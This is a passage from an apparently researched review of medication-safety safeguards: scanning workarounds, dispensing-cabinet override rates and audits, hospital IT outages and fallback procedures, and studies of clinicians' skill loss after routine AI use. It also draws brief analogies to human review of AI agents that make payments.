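The London ward's campaign included a competition, which seems to conflict with Kuitunen and colleagues' finding that comparing nurses or wards by their use of scanning could itself be a barrier. Nurses felt guilt and stigma over failures they could not control. The London ward may have avoided this because it praised the nurses with the best scanning records and also dealt with complaints about the equipment. Ranking nurses without fixing the equipment would probably have led to resentment, or to copied barcodes. Ranking employees by how many of an AI agent's actions they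 review is likely to produce similar behaviour, because they can raise their rank fastest by approving everything without reading it.

Koppel and colleagues reported that changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several workarounds, but gave no figures. They doubted that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help, and recommended making the procedure easier to follow than to avoid. Some of their suggestions are inexpensive, such as testing whether a cart fits through the doors before buying it and writing a policy for what to do when a scan is impossible. That policy would be particularly useful because, without it, each nurse has to invent a substitute for the missing check, and some will give the medication without one.

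The 2020 paper by van der Veen and colleagues suggests reducing the number of patients per nurse or having pharmacy technicians give the medicines. Technicians handle drugs all day and might be more at ease with the equipment, but they would cost money. They would also know less about the patients' conditions, so they would be less likely than nurses to realise that a heart drug was meant for somebody else. The paper calls for a trial that randomises whole groups, such as wards, to test the idea.

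None of these studies is a randomised trial of a way to reduce workarounds, and the London campaign measured scans rather than errors. A randomised trial of such a campaign would need observers to count wrong drugs and wrong doses. The observers would also see whether nurses were scanning the patient or a sticker on the cart.

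## What machine logs and audits show about overrides

Observers can follow a few dozen nurses for a few weeks, but a dispensing cabinet logs every removal. An entry typically records the user, the patient's name as entered, the drug, the dose, the date and time, and whether the user took the drug by override. It doesn't show what happened to the drug after it was removed. The doctor's order is in the ordering system and the dose the patient received is in the administration record, so anyone judging an override must match entries from several systems. They may also have to do this soon after the override, since the VA inspector general's office (VA OIG) found that one of the two main brands of cabinet in VA hospitals generally kept its data for only about 90 days.

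### One month, five override rates

An override rate is usually the number of overrides divided by the number of removals in the same period. Suppose a hospital's profiled cabinets release 10,000 doses in a month, 200 of them by override. Nurses seldom need an override for later doses of a drug, because a pharmacist has already approved the order. Suppose, then, that all 200 overrides are among the 1,000 first doses of new orders. The hospital's nonprofiled cabinets release another 5,000 doses that month, and its patients spend a total of 800 days in the hospital.

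| What the hospital counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per removal from a profiled cabinet | 200 ÷ 10,000 | 2% |
| Overrides per first dose | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |
| Overrides per removal from any cabinet | 200 ÷ 15,000 | 1.3% |
| The same, with every nonprofiled removal counted as an override | 5,200 ÷ 15,000 | 35% |
| Overrides per 100 patient-days | 200 ÷ 800 × 100 | 25 |

The number of overrides per first dose best reflects nurses' habits, because it excludes doses for which they had no reason to use an override. The usual rate, overrides per removal, falls when patients stay longer and take more repeat doses, even if nobody has become more careful.

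An average can also hide large differences between units. If the emergency department accounts for 150 of the overrides and 1,000 of the removals, its rate is 15 per cent, while the rest of the hospital has a rate of 0.6 per cent. The combined rate of 2 per cent is far from both. It would also rise if the emergency department grew, even if every nurse worked the same way as before.

Published override rates are hard to compare. A Saudi hospital reported 1.9 per cent and a US hospital group 0.78 per cent, but the lower rate indicates safer practice only if both counted the same things and treated similar patients. *Pre-post implementation study of a medication-focused order set* (2026), from a children's emergency department in St. Louis, measured overrides per patient encounter instead.

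A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent. If staff let 20 of the agent's 1,000 payments through without the usual check, the override rate is 2 per cent. Including the agent's 49,000 look-ups, which needed no check, would lower the rate to 0.04 per cent.

### Judging whether an override was necessary

Researchers have tried several ways to tell necessary overrides from unnecessary ones, and the results depend heavily on which test they use. In *Assessing and monitoring override medications in automated dispensing devices*, Kowiatek, Weber and Skledar (2006) evaluated which medicines staff gave by override and how often, had an expert panel revise the override list, and measured how opioid overrides changed. A panel can decide which drugs a patient might need urgently, but its list can't show whether a particular patient needed a drug urgently.

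In *Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*, Miller, Shah and colleagues examined all 59 overrides over three months in 2006 at a US psychiatric hospital that had pharmacists on duty around the clock. They compared each drug with the patient's symptoms and the doctor's order, and judged 50 of the overrides (85 per cent) appropriate, most often for a drug to treat acute agitation. The other nine involved errors. Three had no documented order, two involved the wrong drug, two involved the wrong dose, and in one the drug was given by the wrong route. In the ninth, a patient received a sedative despite an allergy warning, although the patient's record disputed the allergy.

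The 85 per cent may be too high. Six of the 59 overrides had no recorded reason why the patient needed the drug, yet the paper classed every override as either appropriate (50) or inappropriate (nine). If it counted those six as appropriate, the evidence supports only 44 of the 59, or 75 per cent. The test also doesn't measure urgency, since a sedative can be appropriate for an agitated patient who could have waited five minutes for it.

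More worryingly, the doses that bypassed the pharmacist were also the most likely to bypass the next check, the scanner, as happened at Vanderbilt. Nurses scanned the drug for only 63 per cent of overrides and the wristband for 58 per cent, compared with 97 per cent normally. Suppose nurses take 2 per cent of doses by override and leave 3 per cent of all doses unscanned. If the two lapses were unrelated, 6 doses in 10,000 would miss both checks. At the drug-scanning rate Miller and colleagues found for overrides, about 75 would. Emergencies explain part of this, because a severely agitated patient's wristband is hard to scan. But a manager who multiplies the two checks' failure rates will badly underestimate how often both fail. So will a company that does the same for its checks on an AI agent, if staff skip several of them when work is urgent.

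In *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022) studied the timing of overrides in the emergency department of a 343-bed children's hospital over ten weeks in late 2019. If the child received the drug before the pharmacist verified the order, this suggested that the override was justified; if the child received it afterwards, the override had probably saved no time. Nurses took the drug about four minutes after the prescription was entered, pharmacists verified the order in a median of four minutes, and the child received the drug after about eight minutes. Nurses would typically have lost little or no time by waiting for the pharmacist, and Paterson and colleagues conclude that most of the situations did not require immediate treatment.

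That conclusion is reasonable for the overrides analysed, but these were only 99 of the 445 in the period. If the others included drugs given on a doctor's spoken order, before anyone typed a prescription, the analysis would have missed the most urgent cases. A nurse at the cabinet can't know whether the pharmacist will take four minutes or 20, so it may be sensible to fetch and prepare the drug in the meantime, even if the approval then arrives first. Showing nurses how far the pharmacist has got with an order would probably prevent more of these overrides than telling them to be patient.

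The strictest test gave the worst result. Said, Joosub and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, reviewed 664 overrides from 13 profiled cabinets at a Saudi hospital between October and December 2022. The override rate was 1.9 per cent, well within the hospital's limit of 5 per cent. But only three of the 664 overrides (0.5 per cent) met all the requirements, which came from ISMP recommendations and the hospital's own rules. Many failed in more than one way:

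| Problem | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| No doctor's order | 33.7% |
| Spoken order that nobody documented | 31.5% |
| Order that was not urgent | 11.0% |
| No record that the patient received the drug | 8.4% |
| Late record that the patient received the drug | 33.7% |
| Error that staff had not recognised | 5.3% |

Some of the 99.5 per cent of overrides that failed the test may still have been necessary. A nurse who gives a life-saving drug on a spoken order and records it late fails the test but has treated the patient correctly. The 5.3 per cent figure is more serious. It represents about 35 errors that nobody had noticed until the researchers went through the records.

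Said and colleagues conclude that the limit should be well below 5 per cent and recommend that a team from several professions monitor overrides. Their results support the monitoring better than the lower limit, because a hospital could cut its override rate from 1.9 to 1 per cent and still have no order on file for a third of its overrides.

An override with no matching doctor's order may reflect poor documentation rather than a medication error. Kester, Baxter and Freudenthal (2006), as summarised by Miller and colleagues, found that 55 of 470 overrides did not match an order. In 47 of these cases someone had failed to document the order properly, for instance after giving it aloud, and the other eight were errors or near misses. Counting all 55 as errors would have overstated the problem almost sevenfold.

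### The audit of Veterans Affairs hospitals

The VA OIG review of August 2025 examined a less visible way to bypass the pharmacist, removing drugs without naming a patient. It began with an anonymous complaint in October 2023 that one hospital was losing track of more than 160,000 doses a year. The auditors found merit in the complaint and extended the review to all VA hospitals with cabinets. They focused on nonprofiled cabinets, where staff could enter "Floor Stock", a location such as "OR 1" or an invented name instead of a patient's name. Because these removals are not strictly overrides, a hospital's override rate may leave them out.

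For one brand, which the review calls cabinet A, the auditors collected six months of removals under such generic entries, from December 2023 to May 2024. They excluded about 623,000 removals of low-risk drugs or supplies, such as flu vaccines and bandages, which left about 23,500 removals of high-risk items. "High-risk" here mainly means attractive to thieves, open to abuse or expensive, which is different from "high-alert". The category includes HIV drugs, keys and prescription pads. The auditors sampled 148 of the high-risk removals and asked the 39 hospitals involved to show which patient had received each drug.

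The hospitals could not fully account for 47 of the 148 sampled removals, or 32 per cent. The auditors had oversampled some groups, including controlled drugs, which hospitals could nearly always trace. After adjusting for this, they estimated that hospitals could not account for 10,900 of the 23,500 removals, or 46 per cent (90 per cent confidence interval 38 to 55 per cent).

The 46 per cent figure covers only high-risk items that staff had removed under a generic entry. These items made up less than 4 per cent of all removals under such entries. The figure doesn't show how often VA staff lose track of drugs in general. The review's summary gives it as a figure for the 2024 fiscal year, but the data cover only half a year.

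It also doesn't measure theft. About 8,700 of the 10,900 removals were of propofol, a sedative that hospitals use during procedures. Nurses took it out in bulk for the day's surgeries or moved it to carts near the patients. Some hospitals could name everyone who had received propofol that day, but not who had received which dose. Some records showed a patient receiving the drug before anyone had taken it from the cabinet. Most of the propofol probably reached patients, but these records would not have revealed someone taking a vial a day for their own use.

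Hospitals failed to trace only one of the 40 controlled drugs in the sample, against 46 of the other 108 items, although staff had used the same kind of vague entry for both. VA rules require hospitals to account for each controlled drug until somebody gives it to a patient, returns it or disposes of it, and to check a sample of the removals every month. These other records probably filled the gaps in the cabinet's log, though staff also seldom take out controlled drugs in bulk, which may explain part of the difference. The auditors rightly declined to estimate a national rate from a single untraced drug. Cabinets do not stop theft by themselves. *The impact of introducing automated dispensing cabinets, barcode medication administration* (2020), a systematic review, found that hospitals with cabinets no longer needed manual counts of controlled drugs at the end of each shift, but that staff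 still diverted some of them.

An AI agent that makes payments from a shared company account can create a similar gap. The log shows that money left the account, but not who requested the payment or which invoice it settled. Even a complete log of the agent's actions would not close this gap unless somebody could match each payment to a request and an invoice.

### Why staff left out the patient's name

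Some staff had good reasons for using generic entries. In an emergency, or when the computer was slow to show the patient's name, they couldn't wait. An outpatient mental health clinic collected its injections in bulk because the cabinet was on another floor. But at one hospital, nurses often chose "Floor Stock" or "Floor Charge" simply because that option was at the top of the menu, above the patients' names. Another VA hospital moved the generic option to the bottom of the list and said this reduced its use.

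Few hospitals had a procedure that would have revealed such habits. Of the 137 hospitals with local guidance on cabinets, 121 had no process for monitoring generic entries. The other 16 required monitoring, but only one could show that it followed its own requirement. Of the other 15, eleven had some evidence of monitoring, one gave no answer, and one had removed the generic option and thought monitoring unnecessary. Another said it did reviews online but could not prove it. At the last, the pharmacy chief learned through the auditors' request that nobody had been monitoring the entries. Eight of the 137 hospitals had written their guidance only after the auditors asked for it.

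Fifteen hospitals with cabinet A explicitly prohibited generic entries for controlled drugs, but staff at ten of them still used such entries, between four and 132 times per hospital in six months. Pharmacy chiefs had to write the rules but often had no authority over the nurses and doctors who used the cabinets.

One pharmacy chief in this position went to the hospital's leadership. The hospital then linked its nonprofiled cabinets to the pharmacy system, so that a patient's name appeared on the screen after check-in. It also limited which drugs staff could remove under a generic entry and increased its monitoring. According to the chief, generic entries fell from 30 to 4 per cent of transactions. There was no comparison hospital, and the effects of the three changes can't be separated. The link to check-in seems the most promising, because it made it easier for staff to choose the correct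 entry.

The auditors learned much less about cabinet B. They received about 239,000 transactions and removed those that seemed to be under a real patient's name, which left 2,500. This would also have removed any transactions under invented but believable names. They couldn't tell which transactions came from profiled cabinets, so they made no national estimate.

VA OIG made three recommendations, and the VA accepted all of them, with a target date of December 2025. VA OIG closed the second, which was to make the national policy require routine monitoring of generic entries, on 9 March 2026. The other two were still open in July 2026. One was to confirm that hospitals have local guidance and follow it, and the other was to ensure that inspectors review controlled drugs removed under generic entries. Rewriting the policy was presumably the easiest of the three, and the audit had already found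 hospitals that did not follow their existing policies.

### Why there is no agreed limit

ISMP (2020) added guidance on cabinet overrides to its best practices for hospitals. It says hospitals should limit the variety of drugs that staff can remove by override and review the list periodically. The list should contain only drugs that patients might need in an emergency, such as antidotes, life-sustaining drugs and treatments for acute pain. Staff should have an order before they remove any drug, though a spoken one is enough. Hospitals should then check whether each override was appropriate, whether somebody transcribed the order and whether the record shows that the patient received the drug. The 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still addresses overrides.

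This guidance gives no acceptable override rate, and Said and colleagues note that no national standard exists. ISMP does set a target for infusion pumps. ISMP (2024) tells hospitals to use the pumps' dose-checking software more than 95 per cent of the time. It can probably set that target because almost every infusion should go through the software, so a higher figure is nearly always better. The right number of overrides depends on how many emergencies a hospital has, whether its pharmacy closes at night and which cabinets it profiles. A limit of 2 per cent could be impossible for an emergency department to meet and far too generous for a rehabilitation ward. Hospitals would also have to agree on a denominator for the override rate before a limit could be set.

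Hospitals therefore set their own limits. The Saudi hospital allowed 5 per cent, while a five-hospital group in Connecticut aimed to stay below 1 per cent, according to Drug Topics' *Toolkit Evaluates Automated Dispensing Station Overrides* (2022).

A hospital can also reduce the need for overrides. *Safe Medication Practices* (2007), which sets out recommendations from ISMP Canada, suggests having off-site pharmacists review orders at night, perhaps through a service that several hospitals share. This seems better than shortening the list of drugs available by override, which may leave a nurse with an urgent order and no pharmacist to approve it.

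### What a low rate can mean

A low override rate may indicate good design. If pharmacists approve orders within minutes and the approved drugs appear on the screen at once, nurses have little reason to override. *The Case for Overrides*, an article in the pharmacy trade magazine PPPmag, explains that nurses ordinarily override when the pharmacy has taken longer than its standard time. The rate therefore partly measures the pharmacy's speed. Jung and colleagues found other causes in their review, including queues at the cabinets, late prescriptions and confusion about when the rules allow an override.

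The override rate can also be low because staff bypass the pharmacist in ways the hospital doesn't count. They may use generic entries on a nonprofiled cabinet, as in the VA. According to the 2005 article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, staff also opened drawers through the cabinet's "inventory" function or took extra doses while a drawer was open. A nurse who takes two vials and keeps one for the next patient avoids an override, but no pharmacist reviews the second patient's dose and the log has no separate entry for it.

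The most troubling possibility is that a low override rate means patients are waiting for their drugs. In *Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets*, a survey at two hospitals in Qatar, most nurses found the time it took for an ordered drug to become available acceptable, but 37 written comments described it as slow, especially for urgent drugs. If managers there pressed nurses to override less, the rate would fall, and some patients would get their pain relief later.

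To tell these possibilities apart, a hospital has to look at individual overrides. It can start with the nurse's reason, if the cabinet records one. After their study, Miller and colleagues' hospital made nurses choose an approved indication, such as chest pain or severe agitation, before the drawer opened. Nurses may choose whichever indication opens the drawer, but free text can reveal more. PPPmag's *Establishing and Managing an ADM Override Compliance System* quotes a nurse who entered "Sent to pharmacy. I'm about to go home." The article treats this as obviously unacceptable, and it doesn't justify an override. But the entry also suggests that the pharmacy had not processed the order by the end of the nurse's shift, which a manager would want to know.

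The drug and the time of day can help explain an override. An override for an antidote needs less explanation than one for a daily blood thinner. Overrides that cluster at night may mean the pharmacy is closed. At the psychiatric hospital, more than half of overrides occurred on the afternoon and evening shift, when most patients were admitted, so new orders were probably waiting for review.

An override that looks ordinary in the log can be serious if a pharmacist has put the order on hold. *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* (Grissinger, 2015) describes a patient in pain who had orders for two long-acting opioids, a combination the pharmacist thought unusual enough to put one order on hold. The nurse used an override to take out the held drug and gave it to the patient. The pharmacists then learned that the patient normally took the short-acting form. The cabinet's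 log would show a common painkiller for a patient in pain, and only the order's status would reveal that the nurse had bypassed a pharmacist's unresolved question. A company should likewise distinguish between letting an AI agent act before anyone has reviewed the action and letting it act after a reviewer has objected.

Finally, the hospital needs to know the outcome. In another of Grissinger's cases, a nurse misread the figure 2 in a comment as a 2 mg dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and withdrew the drug by override without an order. The pharmacy discovered the mistake when it went through the override report the next day, in time to prevent a second dose but not the first. Of the 583 reported override errors that Grissinger analysed, 449 involved cabinets and only two caused harm. Like other incident-report data, these numbers don't show how often overrides go wrong.

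Grissinger also recommends watching staff and asking them why they override, because the logs don't always contain the explanation. At the Connecticut hospitals, for example, the override rate was 0.78 per cent in the first quarter of their 2022 fiscal year, but staff had linked only 32.5 per cent of the overrides to an order. Some of the rest may have had an order that nobody linked. The group planned to raise the linked share to 75 per cent the following year. It would learn much more about its overrides from that than from lowering the override rate further.

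Even a complete override log leaves out patients whose nurses didn't use an override. If a nurse follows the rules and a patient waits 40 minutes for a painkiller, the cabinet records an ordinary removal. To find such delays, a hospital has to measure the time from order to dose for all urgent drugs, whether or not the nurse used an override.

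## Outages, fallback procedures and lost skills

Cabinet logs and barcode records are useful only while the computers work. When the computers fail, a ward suddenly loses its automatic checks for reasons unrelated to how careful its staff are. This makes an outage an imperfect natural experiment. A rise in errors would suggest how many the machines had been preventing, but staff also switch to paper forms that many of them have never used, which causes errors of its own, and the hospital may lose the systems it would use to count errors. Researchers have measured how many hospitals lost services and for how long, but the evidence on what happened to patients' medicines comes mostly from staff.

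### One day without computers

On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Someone had to repair each machine in person. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used automated scans of hospitals' internet services and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34 per cent. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as access to patient records and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than 48.

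The scans cover only services connected to the public internet, so they can't show whether a drug cabinet opened or a bedside scanner worked. Hospitals' own statements provide a little of this information. Dartmouth Health, a New England hospital group, reported that the outage mainly affected some of its computers and access to medication dispensing machines at several hospitals. At Banner Health in Arizona, the tube stations that carry drugs from the pharmacy also stopped working, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The questions health system CIOs have after the global IT outage*. A hospital that planned to send drugs by tube whenever its cabinets failed could have lost both at once.

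The fullest account comes from Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, where staff had to repair more than 50,000 workstations and 5,500 servers. *How Penn Medicine teams stepped up when computers went down* (Sashin, 2024) describes how doctors and nurses filled in paper forms for medication orders and faxed them to the pharmacy. On one heart surgery unit, a nurse ran between floors to make sure the orders arrived. Most key systems were working again by the evening. Mike Tomasetti, a nurse manager, had taken part in a hospital-wide outage exercise within the past year and had recently reorganised his unit's box of paper forms, which presumably helped. The article mentions no medication errors, but it is the hospital group's own tribute to its staff and would be unlikely to report them.

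### Five weeks without electronic records

Ascension, a Catholic group with 140 US hospitals, lost access to its electronic records for much longer. A ransomware attack on 8 May 2024 locked staff out of the records and some systems for ordering medicines, and the company did not announce until 14 June that it had restored access everywhere, according to KFF Health News' *Experts*.

Several Ascension nurses said their hospitals told them to override the drug cabinets during the ransomware attack. One in Rochester, Michigan, described taking a doctor's paper order straight to the machine, with no pharmacist reviewing it first. "I'm the only check," the nurse told Michigan Public for *"It is not safe." Ascension nurses raising alarm during ransomware attack* (2024). Nurses at Vanderbilt had used overrides to get around delays during a change of records system, but at Ascension the override became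 the normal way to get a drug, and nurses had no working scanner to catch a wrong vial afterwards. Some of the Ascension nurses brought up RaDonda Vaught's conviction themselves.

Three weeks into the cyberattack on Ascension, nurses on a newborn unit in Wichita, Kansas, were still checking drugs and doses by hand, according to KCUR's *3 weeks into Ascension cyberattack, Kansas nurses raise patient safety concerns* (2024). Marvin Ruckle, a nurse on the unit, nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paper record was confusing. Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse at another Wichita hospital, said she nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug because she couldn't scan it. An emergency doctor in Detroit said a paperwork mix-up led staff to give a man another patient's narcotic. His breathing slowed so much that he needed a ventilator.

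Reporters could not check these accounts against patients' records, and Ascension declined to discuss them. A spokesperson said care was continuing with "minimal to no interruption". Staff in several states described the same missing checks, so the problem probably wasn't confined to a few anxious nurses. But a handful of incidents across 140 hospitals isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

KFF Health News also cites University of Minnesota researchers who found that hospital patients are more likely to die during a cyberattack. Medication errors are only one possible reason. A Michigan nurse described a woman with low blood sugar who died after staff waited four hours for lab results that never came.

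The length of the outage probably made it much harder to manage. John Clark, a pharmacy executive at the University of Michigan, told KFF Health News that most emergency plans cover one to three days. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article on the CrowdStrike incident, hospitals forced onto emergency procedures by a successful attack use them for more than 24 days on average. In an outage that long, a hospital also has to reduce its workload. At least 125 staff at the Rochester hospital signed a petition to temporarily cut elective surgery and non-emergency admissions. This seems reasonable, since every dose takes longer on paper and tired staff are more likely to make mistakes.

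### How a ward gets medicines during a failure

A fallback is how work continues when the automated system is unavailable or cannot be trusted. The fallback a ward needs depends on which part of the system has failed. Suppose again that a doctor orders piperacillin-tazobactam for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

If only the cabinet breaks down, the order still reaches the pharmacist, who should notice the allergy. If the order is safe, the pharmacy would send someone to the ward with the drug from its own stock, and the nurse would scan it at the bedside as usual. The ward loses time and the cabinet's log, but keeps its main checks on the drug.

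If the link between the pharmacy and the dispensing cabinet fails, the cabinet no longer receives pharmacists' decisions. Newly approved drugs don't appear on the patient's profile, so nurses have to phone the pharmacy and then use the override. A nurse who doesn't phone can take out an antibiotic without learning that the pharmacist rejected it because the patient is allergic.

If the records system or the whole network fails, the doctor writes the order on paper, and somebody faxes it or carries it to the pharmacy. The pharmacist reviews it without the usual software warnings and perhaps without the allergy list. The pharmacy then sends the dose, or the nurse takes it from the cabinet by override. At the bedside, the nurse compares the wristband, the label and the paper order by eye and records the dose on paper.

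| What fails | How the ward gets a new drug | Checks that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The cabinet | Pharmacy sends the dose | Cabinet's access control and log |
| The link from pharmacy to cabinet | Nurse phones the pharmacy, then overrides | Cabinet's check against the approved list |
| The records system or network | Paper order goes to the pharmacy by fax or by hand | Software warnings, approved list, bedside scan |
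| The same, with no pharmacist involved | Nurse takes the paper order to the cabinet and overrides | All of the above except the cabinet's access control and log, plus the pharmacist's review |

Cabinets don't all behave the same way in an outage. Ascension's still opened by override, while several Dartmouth Health hospitals had trouble accessing theirs. A plan that relied on the override would have worked for Ascension's nurses, though not safely, but might have left Dartmouth Health's nurses without drugs.

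AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), consensus advice from a US patient safety organisation, describes a case that shows the value of software warnings. While electronic records were unavailable (downtime), a doctor prescribed the blood thinner Coumadin to a patient already taking a drug that strengthens its effect. No alert appeared, laboratory results came back late, and the patient developed internal bleeding.

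The guidance recommends extra fax machines, runners to carry orders and drugs, printed reference books, and a second person to check work at the riskiest steps. It also recommends drills. One hospital pharmacist logged on to the pharmacy's backup computer and found it had no access to laboratory results, which pharmacists need to adjust doses for patients with poor kidney function. The guidance doesn't measure how many errors its advice prevents, but finding a missing permission before an emergency is worthwhile.

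Even a competent switch to paper produces errors. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) covers an unplanned outage in intensive care at King's College Hospital in London. A comparison of 47 patients' paper charts with their electronic prescriptions found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. That is about one error for every two patients, though the rate per drug would be lower, since intensive care patients usually receive many drugs. Pharmacists double-checked charts during the outage, but the timing kept them from doing so consistently.

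An electronic backup can avoid some of the copying. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that used a separate emergency prescribing system during a planned 90-minute shutdown. Staff issued 22 orders, ten of them for medicines, and completed them in an average of 19 minutes. The test was easy because the shutdown began at 2 a.m. and everyone had advance notice. A backup on the same network might also fail in an attack.

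### What downtime reports leave out

Researchers searched 80,381 safety reports and found only 76 that explicitly described an event during downtime. Of these, 37 concerned laboratory tests and 11 concerned ordering or giving medicines. In 35 of the 76 reports (46 per cent), the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff had not followed it. Only 21 (28 per cent) indicated that staff had carried out the procedure successfully.

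These percentages don't show how often staff follow downtime procedures, because an outage that goes smoothly generates no safety report. The small total doesn't show that downtime is safe either, because errors during an outage can be reported late or not at all. AMC PSO's guidance describes an eight-hour outage that also affected the hospital's system for reporting errors. The hospital had no paper version of that system, and it took three days to learn that a patient had received the wrong drug and needed treatment. Elsewhere, a nurse noticed laboratory results under the wrong patient's name after a planned shutdown but didn't report it, explaining that "this kind of thing is bound to happen when the computer goes down!"

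### Failures that look like normal work

A partial failure can be more dangerous than a blank screen, which everyone notices, because the screen still shows information and staff have no reason to doubt it. Suppose a doctor stops a patient's blood thinner just after the link to the cabinet fails. The cabinet still lists the drug, the nurse takes it out as usual, and the log shows an ordinary removal. The bedside scanner will warn the nurse if it uses an up-to-date record, but if it uses the same outdated list, it will approve the dose, just as the scanner in Pennsylvania approved lamivudine after the pharmacy had entered the wrong drug.

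Staff interviewed for *Exploring the Benefits, Barriers and Improvement Opportunities in Implementing Automated Dispensing Cabinets* described failures of this kind. At one point they stopped refilling a cabinet because the linked stock system wasn't recording the refills. In other cases, staff removed medicines correctly, but the removals never appeared in the patient's electronic record. The interviewee who described this was concerned about billing, but a doctor relying on that record could also conclude that the patient hadn't had the drug.

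A total outage can also look partial at first. In another case from AMC PSO's guidance, a hospital's main power line to a server room failed over a holiday weekend. Backup batteries kept some equipment running, so the team took 30 minutes to realise how serious the problem was. Then the batteries ran out and the whole records and communications network went down.

Hospitals can create a partial failure themselves if some doctors stay logged in after others have moved to paper, because neither record is then complete. For planned shutdowns, AMC PSO suggests closing the ordering system first, so that pharmacists and nurses can finish handling the electronic orders before the other systems shut down. For recovery, it suggests restoring the pharmacy and laboratory systems before the ordering system, and checking that the medication record is current before clinicians use it. Otherwise, a nurse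 might see a dose listed as overdue and give it again, because the first dose was recorded only on paper.

According to the guidance, the pharmacy and laboratory may need two to three hours of staff time during recovery for every hour of downtime. A hospital that sends its extra staff home as soon as the systems are running again would leave the recovery work undone.

An AI agent could also fail partially, for example by checking invoices against last month's price list. Its log would show completed payments, so somebody would have to compare its price list with the current one to notice the error.

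### Whether staff can still do the work by hand

Every fallback depends on people being able to do what the machine normally does. There is little direct evidence from nursing and pharmacy on whether they can. Nurses' accounts of the outages show that many struggled, but not that they struggled because they had lost skills.

Most of the junior doctors and nurses on Tomasetti's unit at Penn had never used paper processes, so they had no paper skills to lose. Watson, the intensive care nurse in Wichita, had used paper charts for about half her career, but she missed the old arrangement for getting paper orders to other departments quickly. Kris Fuentes, who looks after newborns at an Ascension hospital in Austin, Texas, also remembered paper charts. She said the attack had set her hospital back 20 years, but "not even with the tools we had then", according to WGBH's *How the Ascension cyberattack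 is disrupting care at hospitals* (2024). Training would have helped the staff at Penn, but Watson and Fuentes mainly needed forms, runners and a pharmacy organised to handle paper.

AMC PSO's guidance suggests that relying on electronic checks may weaken nurses' skill in confirming who a patient is. It warns against leading questions such as "Are you Mrs Jones?", because a confused patient may say yes. The claim about weakened skill is plausible, but it is expert opinion. A hospital could test it by running a simulated drug round without scanners and with some wrong drugs and wristbands. If nurses who had used scanners for years missed more of the errors than equally experienced nurses who had not, that would be much better evidence of a lost skill.

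### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025).

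Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the examinations without AI afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

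The fall in detection rate may be real but have a cause other than lost skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the centres' workload had nearly doubled, from 795 examinations to 1,382, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

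The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated this benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without AI. That is possible, but a heavier workload or different patients would more simply explain why detection fell below the original rate both with and without AI.

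It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations. In a reply to letters about the paper, Budzyń and two co-authors said the study was designed to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions.

Two other studies found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

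This contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in detecting those. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points.

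*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, because AI remained in use throughout. A Japanese centre installed it in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers analysed 4,712 examinations over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, but doctors could have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a small loss of skill.

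The colonoscopy studies give reason to monitor unaided performance, but they don't establish that AI makes it worse. Doctors using the tool still carried out the whole examination, so they kept practising most of the task. An accountant who hands every invoice to an AI agent would get much less practice, and could lose more skill than these studies suggest.

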